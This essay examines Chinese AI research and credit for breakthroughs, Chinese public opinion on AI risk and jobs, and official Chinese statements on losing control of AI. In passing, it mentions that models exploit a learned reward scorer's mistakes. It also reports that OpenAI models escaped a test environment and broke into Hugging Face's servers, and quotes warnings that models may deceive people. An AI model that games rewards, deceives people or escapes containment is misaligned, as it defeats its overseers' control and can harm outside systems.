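DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It used GRPO to train the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text, without any worked examples of reasoning. Simple rules rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the answers, because models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

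Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, or about 5.3 million answers in total over the whole run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

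R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

R1 was a fast replication of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had previewed a smaller reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview and a month before Google released its first. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But R1 was not fully independent of American work, because OpenAI had already shown the approach was worth trying.

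The paper's account of R1 may contribute more to science than the model itself. Within about a week of its release, the American company Hugging Face had begun a public attempt to reproduce R1. Universities and smaller companies learned a great deal from R1, even if OpenAI already knew everything in the paper.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot's best-documented contribution in 2025 was to show that an American invention worked at scale. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters) called Muon, after testing it on small models. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that training larger models with Muon took only about half as much compute as with the usual optimiser.

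For Kimi K2 in July, Moonshot added a limit that stops attention scores from growing too large. It trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training AI models, now includes Muon with Moonshot's adjustment as an option. Kimi K3's 2026 method for long texts also builds on earlier university research.

Alibaba's main candidate is gated attention. It multiplies attention's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from its input X:

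Y′ = Y × σ(XW).

The gate lets the model reduce the influence of information it doesn't need. In ordinary attention, the weights on the earlier tokens must add up to 100%, so when none of them is useful, the model tends to put the spare weight on the first token. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that gating cut the first token's share from 47% to under 5%. It also made training more stable.

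Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, so the new part was finding where to put them in attention and showing that they help large models. Alibaba used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, and the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. Arcee, a small American lab, used gated attention and Muon in its Trinity models.

Chinese labs have produced several methods that Western developers use. Most of them make transformers or reinforcement learning more efficient or more stable, while the transformer itself was a new architecture that the field then built on. This is a difference of degree, because the transformer also combined and improved older ideas.

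### Cost and market shocks

DeepSeek V2 cost 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Liang told the interviewer that DeepSeek still made a small profit and that its rivals' costs were much higher.

Price is an unreliable measure of cost, since companies can subsidise a model or charge a large margin. American labs have also made large price cuts. Two months after DeepSeek-V2, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, priced more than 60% below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

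The $5.6 million figure for training V3 also covers only part of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said it excluded earlier research and test runs.

Market reactions are even weaker evidence of new science. American technology stocks fell on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out and a month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost. Investors were reacting to R1's possible effect on chip spending and to the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app.

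R1 also changed what other companies did. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* credits DeepSeek with starting a race among Chinese companies to release open models. ByteDance's video generator Seedance drew legal threats from studios in 2026 after a realistic clip of two film stars fighting spread online, and ByteDance paused the model's worldwide release, according to Gul.

### Three ways to assign credit

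Credit for a breakthrough can go to the country where the company has its headquarters, where the researchers worked, or where they trained, and these are often different countries. For example, four researchers at the Beijing laboratory of Microsoft, an American company, introduced residual networks in 2015.

Very deep networks had been hard to train, because adding layers could make them worse. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction F(x) to its input x instead of replacing it:

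output = x + F(x).

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) introduced residual connections, which add a block's input, x, to the change the block computes, F(x). A block can therefore leave its input almost unchanged by making F(x) close to zero. The researchers trained a network with 152 layers and won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 3.57%. A 2025 analysis by the journal *Nature* found that the paper was the most-cited of the century so far. Transformers use residual connections around every attention layer, so every leading American model depends on them.

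All four authors had studied in China. The result is American if judged by headquarters, but Chinese if judged by place of work or training. The transformer is American by headquarters and place of work, but only one of its eight authors earned a first degree in the United States. Two earned theirs in India, and one each in Britain, Canada, Germany, Poland and Ukraine.

Baidu's case is the reverse of Microsoft's. In 2017, an international team at the Chinese company's laboratory in California showed that error falls predictably as the amount of training data grows, in translation, speech and other tasks. Baidu had made this central observation just over two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. OpenAI's study added precise rules for model size and compute, and the company then acted on them by training GPT-3.

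The table applies all three rules to eight results. "Mixed" means that no country trained a clear majority of the researchers.

| Result | Headquarters | Place of work | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks (2015) | United States | China | China |
| Transformer (2017) | United States | United States | Mixed |
| Learning from human feedback (2017) | United States | United States and Britain | Mixed |
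| Baidu's scaling study (2017) | China | United States | Mixed |
| OpenAI's scaling laws (2020) | United States | United States | United States |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | China | China | China |
| o1 (2024) | United States | United States | Mixed |
| R1 (2025) | China | China | China |
| **Total for the United States** | **5** | **4** | **1** |
| **Total for China** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
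| **Shared or mixed** | **0** | **1** | **4** |

DeepMind is listed as American in the headquarters column because Google's parent company owns it. The American total falls from five to one as the rule changes, because American labs recruit from all over the world. China's total stays at three, but the three entries change. Baidu's study counts as Chinese only by headquarters, while residual networks count as Chinese only by place of work and training.

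The choice of results affects the count as much as the rule for assigning credit. Replacing OpenAI's scaling laws with GRPO would make the count by headquarters four Western and four Chinese. Leaving out the Baidu study instead, which few people would put on a list of breakthroughs, would make it five Western and two Chinese.

Each rule for assigning credit suits a different question. Headquarters shows which government can most easily regulate the company that owns the work. Where the researchers work is a better guide to where the skills are, and where they trained shows which education system produced them.

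Simple factual errors can also move credit between countries. DeepSeek trained R1 from its own V3 and used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 only for smaller versions. But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, which would make it partly American.

### Where leading researchers come from and work

MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers whose papers were accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. It treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and a more selective group as the top 2%. It defined a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

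| Researchers in 2022 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, first degree | 47% | 18% |
| Top 20%, place of work | 28% | 42% |
| Top 2%, first degree | 26% | 28% |
| Top 2%, place of work | 12% | 57% |

China trained more than twice as many of the top 20% of AI researchers as the United States did, but more of that group worked in the United States than in China. The two countries trained about the same number of the top 2%, but almost five times as many of that group worked in the United States as in China. Much of the American lead in research therefore depended on people who had studied elsewhere, many of them in China.

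China was keeping or attracting back a growing share. In 2019, only 11% of the top 20% worked there. The 2022 figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. At NeurIPS 2025, more lead authors were based in China than in the United States.

DeepSeek shows what a mostly home-grown team can achieve. Liang said that the V2 team included nobody who had returned from overseas and consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution later examined the backgrounds of the people credited on five DeepSeek papers. Of those they could trace, more than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Liang's statement may have been true of the V2 team, but it doesn't describe everyone who worked on DeepSeek's papers.

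### Liang on originality and imitation

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years by which people often said China lagged. He thought China would always be a follower unless that changed.

Liang's interviewer described a common belief that Americns go "from 0 to 1" by inventing technology, while Chinese companies go "from 1 to 10" by finding uses for it. Liang thought this had been true for about thirty years but did not have to stay true. He said Chinese companies had enough money but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for research.

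Liang gave MLA as an example of what DeepSeek's researchers could do. A young researcher had summarised how attention designs were changing and decided to try an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team to develop the idea, and getting it to work took months. Liang called V2, the model that introduced MLA, "quite ordinary" by the standards of American innovation, and thought it had surprised Silicon Valley because it came from a Chinese company.

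He also estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to less efficient use of data. He had no direct way to check this, since the leading American labs keep their methods secret.

Liang knew the Chinese industry well, so his remarks count as evidence, but they also served DeepSeek's interests. A company that wants to recruit ambitious researchers benefits from being seen as the exception in a country of imitators. His claim that China had "basically" taken no part in real innovation also leaves out residual networks, which Chinese researchers developed in Beijing, though for an American company.

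By 2026 he seemed more confident about research than about overtaking the United States. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of an investor meeting in which he expected America to stay ahead in capability for now while China made AI cheap. He also described letting staff spend at least half their time on research they chose themselves. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* quotes a speaker at a January meeting of Chinese AI leaders who thought innovation might emerge as people became more willing to take risks, but did not think this was very likely.

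### Forecasts and forum debates

In 2018, the annual State of AI Report predicted that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough" within a year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* counts this prediction as correct, on the grounds that Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes.

That is a low bar, because a contest win is a good result on one benchmark, fast training is an engineering feat, and neither changed how most labs build AI. The same scorecard also marks as correct a forecast that DeepMind would make "a major breakthrough" in biology, which it did with AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 later won its lead developers a Nobel Prize. If all of these count as breakthroughs, the word is too broad to be useful for comparing countries.

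A 2025 forecast with a clearer test predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* stated that the result had to cover broad capability and that a "narrow subtask win" would not be enough. The 2026 report then graded the forecast correct because Kimi K3 had come first in web development, though by the essay's standard it should have been graded wrong.

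*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected old predictions that China would not matter in AI and asked people to admit their mistakes. Several commenters replied that China was following quickly, as they had expected, and was not leading. The writer Garrison Lovely argued that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier". He thought they might have lowered the cost of reaching it, but that nobody outside the American labs knew how efficient those labs were.

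The post's author asked what evidence would change people's minds, but the two sides never agreed on a test. They partly meant different things by "breakthrough". R1 can be a major breakthrough in cost and openness even if earlier models could already do the same tasks, so both sides could be right.

### Whether a short list proves a lack of originality

Major AI breakthroughs are rare everywhere, so a short list of Chinese ones does not prove that Chinese labs cannot invent, though some people treat it as proof. The transformer, learning from human feedback, scaling laws and o1 came over eight years, about one every two years. A country that produced breakthroughs at random at that rate would have a 22% chance of producing none in three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, so even an empty list for them would have been weak evidence that they cannot invent.

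The argument is stronger for the years before 2023. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had money and large research staffs and published many papers, yet few of their results changed how the rest of the world built AI. Liang attributes this to Chinese companies preferring quick profits from known technology. A lack of ability is a much less likely explanation, since Chinese-trained researchers made one of the field's most important discoveries while working for Microsoft in Beijing.

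Computing power also affects which labs make a breakthrough first. OpenAI could discover the benefits of scale partly because it could afford to train very large models, while Chinese labs, short of chips, have mostly found ways to use less compute.

### Whether English-language lists undercount China

The opposite argument is that lists compiled in English, after the fact, leave out Chinese work. English-speaking readers depend on few sources. Another forum post, *towards an understanding of the chinese ai scene*, asks for news sources from inside China, even though its author had already listed the world's main contenders to build superintelligence.

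The language barrier probably matters little for methods like MLA and GRPO. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their main technical papers in English, and American analysts praised DeepSeek's V2 paper within weeks of its release. An English-language list of breakthroughs is more likely to miss work that companies describe only in Chinese, such as systems built for factories or government offices.

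Hindsight can make a list of breakthroughs more or less accurate. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but few people outside the field had heard of it until R1 appeared eleven months later. A list made at the end of 2024 would probably have omitted GRPO, while one made today would include it. But hindsight can also make a list less accurate when people remember a famous product and forget the earlier work behind it, as with Baidu's scaling study.

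Secrecy biases the lists in both directions. China gets too little credit if OpenAI or Anthropic uses a Chinese method in a closed model, because outsiders cannot see it. It gets too much if an American lab had already invented a method credited to China and kept it secret. Luong writes that Chinese advances in model design and training are now "industry standards", but names no Western company as an example. The open models from Mistral, Meta and Arcee show that some Western developers have adopted Chinese methods, but not how much the leading closed models rely on them.

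## What people in China think about AI risk and job losses

How hard a government can push AI depends partly on what its people will accept. In surveys, people in China are far more positive about AI than Americans are. But most of these surveys cover everyday products and work, and the few that cover losing control of AI have more mixed results.

### The same questions in both countries

Two recent studies used the same questions in China and the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The first row of the table uses Gillespie's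 results as Lawfare reports them.

| Answer | Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Gillespie and colleagues | 69% | 35% |
| I trust AI | Edelman | 87% | 32% |
| I embrace the growing use of AI | Edelman | 54% | 17% |
| I reject the growing use of AI | Edelman | 10% | 49% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's work lives, rather than harm them | Edelman | 71% | 40% |
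| People like me will be left behind by generative AI, rather than gain from it | Edelman | 26% | 54% |
| Business leaders will not be honest about which jobs AI eliminates | Edelman | 39% | 70% |

The reported level of trust in AI depends on how surveys measure it. Edelman asked people to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust. Gillespie and colleagues combined seven questions, such as whether people would rely on an AI system's information or share their own with it. By that measure, 68% of people in China were willing to trust AI, 19 points lower than in Edelman's survey.

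In January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of American ones told the polling company Ipsos that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures from the 2026 AI Index of more than 85% for China and less than 45% for the US. If the figures are comparable, people in both countries have become more positive about AI, and the gap between them has hardly changed.

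Ipsos (2026) found that people in 17 of 28 countries were less likely than a year earlier to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. Across the Asia-Pacific region, 64% said AI products made them excited and 52% said nervous, so at least 16% said both. In North America, 29% said excited and 65% said nervous. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and most were pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

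### Similar risks, different confidence in the rules

The average scores from Gillespie's survey show where the two publics differ most. The last column divides the difference between the countries by the length of the scale to make the rows comparable.

| Average score | Scale | China | United States | Difference as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risks of AI | 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 8% |
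| Perceived benefits of AI | 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 15% |
| Trust in AI | 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 20% |
| Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 30% |

People in China see almost as much risk in AI as Americans do, but they are much more confident that existing rules will deal with it. In a summary of Chinese results published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen one, yet only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. 69% considered current safeguards sufficient. According to Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed and well below the average of 54%.

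Across all 47 countries, confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. The researchers warn that the correlation doesn't prove causation, since people who already like AI may also think better of the rules. But it fits the Chinese pattern and suggests that the optimism could weaken quickly if people lost confidence in the government's handling of AI.

The difference in worry is also recent. In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the average worry score was 2.6 in both countries. Two years later it was 3.0 in the United States and 2.4 in China, the only one of 17 countries where it fell. Chinese users' willingness to rely on AI also fell, from 5.3 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, so greater exposure to AI did not simply make them more trusting.

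### How far the surveys can be trusted

Online panels reach an unrepresentative part of China's population. In Gillespie's Chinese sample, 76% had a university degree, whereas only about 15% of the population had any higher education in the 2020 census. People over 65 made up 10% of the sample instead of the expected 17%, and respondents were more likely than the general population to live in cities. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, which is reassuring. But those controls can't reveal the views of villagers who never join survey panels.

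In Edelman's survey, 36% of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans. Income alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap between the countries, although the poorest quarter of an online panel is probably better off than the poorest quarter of China's population.

Caution about criticising the government is harder to correct for. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, although it asked respondents in other countries. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick have used list experiments to estimate how much such caution can matter. In a list experiment, each person sees several statements and reports only how many they agree with. A random half of the sample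 sees one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. About 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

Praising or criticising a product is much safer than criticising the Party, so subtracting 20 or 40 points from answers about chatbots on that basis would be unjustified. But the question about safeguards comes close to asking whether the government is doing its job, and Chinese and American scores differ most on it. Either real confidence or self-censorship would produce that gap.

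Edelman's Chinese respondents also gave high ratings to almost everyone. For example, 84% trusted online personalities who cover technology to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of Americans. Part of the 55-point gap in trust in AI may therefore reflect a habit of giving favourable ratings. This is less of a problem for questions that made people choose between a good and a bad outcome. On those about work and being left behind, the gap was still large, at about 30 points. The difference in attitudes is very likely real, but the trust scores probably exaggerate it.

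Even honest survey answers can be hard to interpret. Asterisk's essay argues that Chinese optimism and fear can look the same from outside, because many families remember the 1990s, when state-owned companies began to lay off tens of millions of workers. Someone may rush to learn AI because they expect it to take jobs, and then appear in a survey as an enthusiastic user. People can also like the technology and still worry about their children's prospects. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) found that belief in a better life for the next generation had fallen by 13 points in China within a year. Over the same period, China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose, according to Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*.

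### Loss of control, a pause and cooperation

Liking AI products is weak evidence of how someone judges the risk of human extinction. The most detailed survey of views on that risk in China covers only an elite group. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities through online forums open only to current students. They took much of their wording from American polls, mostly from 2023.

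| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51 to 61% for, 19 to 25% against |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 55 to 82%, depending on the wording |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% find it at least moderately likely |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% worried | 44% find it somewhat or very likely that AI will cause extinction |
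| Effects of AI on daily life | 49% worry little or not at all | 72% worry little or not at all |

The students were less willing than American adults to pause AI and less worried about extinction, but more worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. The comparison is loose because it is between students at two top universities and adults of all ages, surveyed about a year apart. The questions about the human race also differed, because one measured worry and the other measured how likely people thought the outcome was.

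When asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, the students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first, with 27% of first choices, and existential risk second. But when they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last on a similar list. These rankings are consistent, since a person can think that extinction would be the worst thing AI might do but that something else is more likely to cause it.

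61% of the students disagreed that AI would develop safely without China and the United States working together, and 26% agreed. American opinion was mixed. In polls from late 2023, 59% of voters supported a joint ban on AI in drone warfare, but 71% of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. The students' answers on regulation and cooperation match official Chinese policy. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give an ID from the messaging app WeChat to be paid, which may have made some of them answer more cautiously.

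In an earlier survey of a wider Chinese sample, run by AI researcher Zeng Yi's centre in Beijing, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one option, 33% wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among students. In the same survey, 91% wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in public services. Chinese respondents seem to prefer rules to a pause, whereas a majority of Americans said they would accept both.

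There is less evidence about Chinese researchers. Zeng's centre asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. About three quarters thought it was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. They answered no later than May 2023, before reasoning models existed, so their timelines are out of date.

An international survey of 2,778 AI researchers covered catastrophe more directly, and half of them put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. Repeating the survey among Chinese researchers would raise the same problem and introduce differences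 in translation.

### Scientists who warn of extreme risk and those who doubt it

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have publicly warned of extreme risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

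In 2023, Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, and a statement that compared the risk from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

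Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Yao and the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has called for the two countries to build trust so that they can address existential risks together.

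MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose statements that help its case. The collection shows that prominent Chinese scientists can make such statements and keep their positions, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no debate about these risks, because researchers there know the science fiction and the predictions of doom, and many follow the debate on X and other international platforms.

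The doubters have different reasons. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a general AI institute in Beijing, has long argued that models trained on huge amounts of data imitate intelligence without understanding. If he is right, today's models are not close to escaping human control, though a better design might still be dangerous. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in 2023 that ending innovation would threaten humanity more than the uncertainty innovation brings. He has a commercial interest in that view, as do American executives who say the same.

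Some Chinese scholars object more to who defines AI risk than to the idea that the risk exists. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao Qian works, describes American talk of existential risk from frontier models as a way to present Silicon Valley's companies as essential partners in controlling the danger. That may accurately describe some companies' motives, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The article's view is compatible with Xiao's, since a person can think a risk is serious and still suspect a rival of exploiting it.

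### Youth unemployment and driverless taxis

China's unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who are not students reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the statistics office changed its method in late 2023. More than 12 million students graduated that year. The figure is poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because the rate rises every summer as graduates look for work, and a weak property market had hurt hiring long before companies used much generative AI. But any jobs AI removes will come out of an already weak market for young people.

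Driverless taxis have caused one of the most visible disputes over jobs. In the summer of 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan petitioned officials to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, saying they were taking work from ordinary drivers. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Censors also removed posts about crashes involving automated driving.

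Robotaxi services kept expanding despite the complaints. Baidu says its robotaxis gave about 0.9 million rides in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, including some outside China. Chinese drivers have few ways to press their case, since the government does not allow independent unions.

### What the courts have ruled

Employees with ordinary contracts have done better. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out, and employers have tried to use this rule to replace workers with AI.

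In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. Arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision rather than an unforeseeable outside event, and awarded him about 790,000 yuan (roughly $110,000). In April 2026, a court in Hangzhou publicised a similar ruling that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker who checked the output of AI models. He had refused a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month after AI took over part of his job.

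These rulings make replacing workers more expensive but don't forbid it. A lawful dismissal of this kind normally costs one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice that. For someone with ten years' service, the company pays 20 months' wages instead of 10. If software can do the whole job for very little, the company recovers the money in under two years. A worker can ask for the job back instead, but that is little use once the company has closed the department.

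The rulings also protect only people who already have an employment contract, so they don't help graduates who are never hired or the many drivers who are self-employed. Stronger protection could even make companies slower to hire if they expect AI to do the work soon.

### A free hand or a fear of unrest

A common argument is that Chinese optimism about AI leaves the government free to promote it as fast as it likes. Lawfare treats the lack of popular resistance as a clear competitive edge over the United States. The government's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, fits this view. It aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The New York Times.

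The opposite argument is that a government without elections has more reason to fear unrest, and so will be more careful than Washington. The AI Plus plan also calls for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. In January 2026, the labour ministry promised a policy on AI's effects on work. The authorities also publicised the rulings in Beijing and Hangzhou as examples for other employers, which is evidence of new caution about AI even though the rulings themselves applied a law from 2008.

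China is more cautious about dismissals than the United States, where most employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason. The US government's July 2025 AI plan proposed retraining and research into job losses, but no limit on replacing people with AI.

Censorship counts against the simplest version of the free-hand argument, because a government sure of public support would have little need to delete complaints. But censorship also lets officials keep their policies unchanged, at least until people are angry enough to protest anyway. Judging by the robotaxi figures, officials seem to have mostly done so thus far. A case where the government delayed a profitable use of AI mainly to save jobs would be better evidence of caution.

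Fear of unrest seems to affect how companies treat their staff more than how fast they adopt AI. Neither has much to do with how carefully a lab trains its next model, so a government could protect the job of every taxi driver in Wuhan and still take large risks in developing frontier AI. In Edelman's survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said they would be keener to use generative AI if there were an income safety net for people who lost their jobs to it, compared with 54% of Americans.

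## Whether China is racing, and what a narrow gap does to safety

Many people in the American AI industry think the United States can't slow down AI development. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out their reasoning in four steps. They think that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, that it can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. The second step depends partly on the size of the gap, since a country with a long lead could slow down for a while and still be ahead. The third is a claim about China's intentions.

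### Two readings of China's aims

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts in every field. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, which is the purpose of the AI Plus plan. In his view, China is running several races at once, for efficient models, wide adoption, robots and domestically made chips. Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

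Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, says AI is now by far the technology that China's leaders care about most. But he thinks they judge each new result on its merits, while Americans tend to ask whether it means AGI is close.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and he calls himself an outlier in how seriously he takes such statements. Chan adds Alibaba. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

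The state supports the companies whatever it thinks of their goal. In July 2026, a spokesman for China's planning agency praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with around a trillion parameters, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. He also promised more basic research on training large models and on agents.

Both readings can be true, because one describes the leadership and the other describes the labs. Larger models and better chips are useful for both AGI and practical AI. A country short of chips also has reason to say it prefers cheap, practical AI, whether or not it wants to build AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that each country's idea of AGI reflects its own strengths. Chinese researchers tend to expect it to come gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden advance in software. If she is right,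 China's aims could change once it has more chips. If Beijing gave one lab a large share of the country's best chips for a single training run, that would be strong evidence of a race for AGI.

### Official warnings about losing control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "measures to forestall loss of control" and for AI that is "always under human control", according to excerpts quoted by MIRI.

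The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, 钟言 (2026) blamed the American approach of letting the market lead. The commentary also criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

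*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, when 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers, though, take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

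The warning is one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. 青原 wants red lines and emergency plans, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not call for anyone to slow down. The journal's editors evidently stood by the warning, because they repeated it eleven days later in a shorter article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

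China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one, with safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In the spring, the justice minister had promised faster work on AI legislation, and the planning agency had made the same promise in July. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" for supervised testing. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws.

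Whether such a law reduces the risk of losing control depends on what officials mean by *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks from AI, starting with threats to "political security". He also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. A government with those priorities could pass a strict AI law that mostly strengthens censorship and defends against American models.

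China has been willing to talk to Washington. The two presidents agreed in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little to their accounts.

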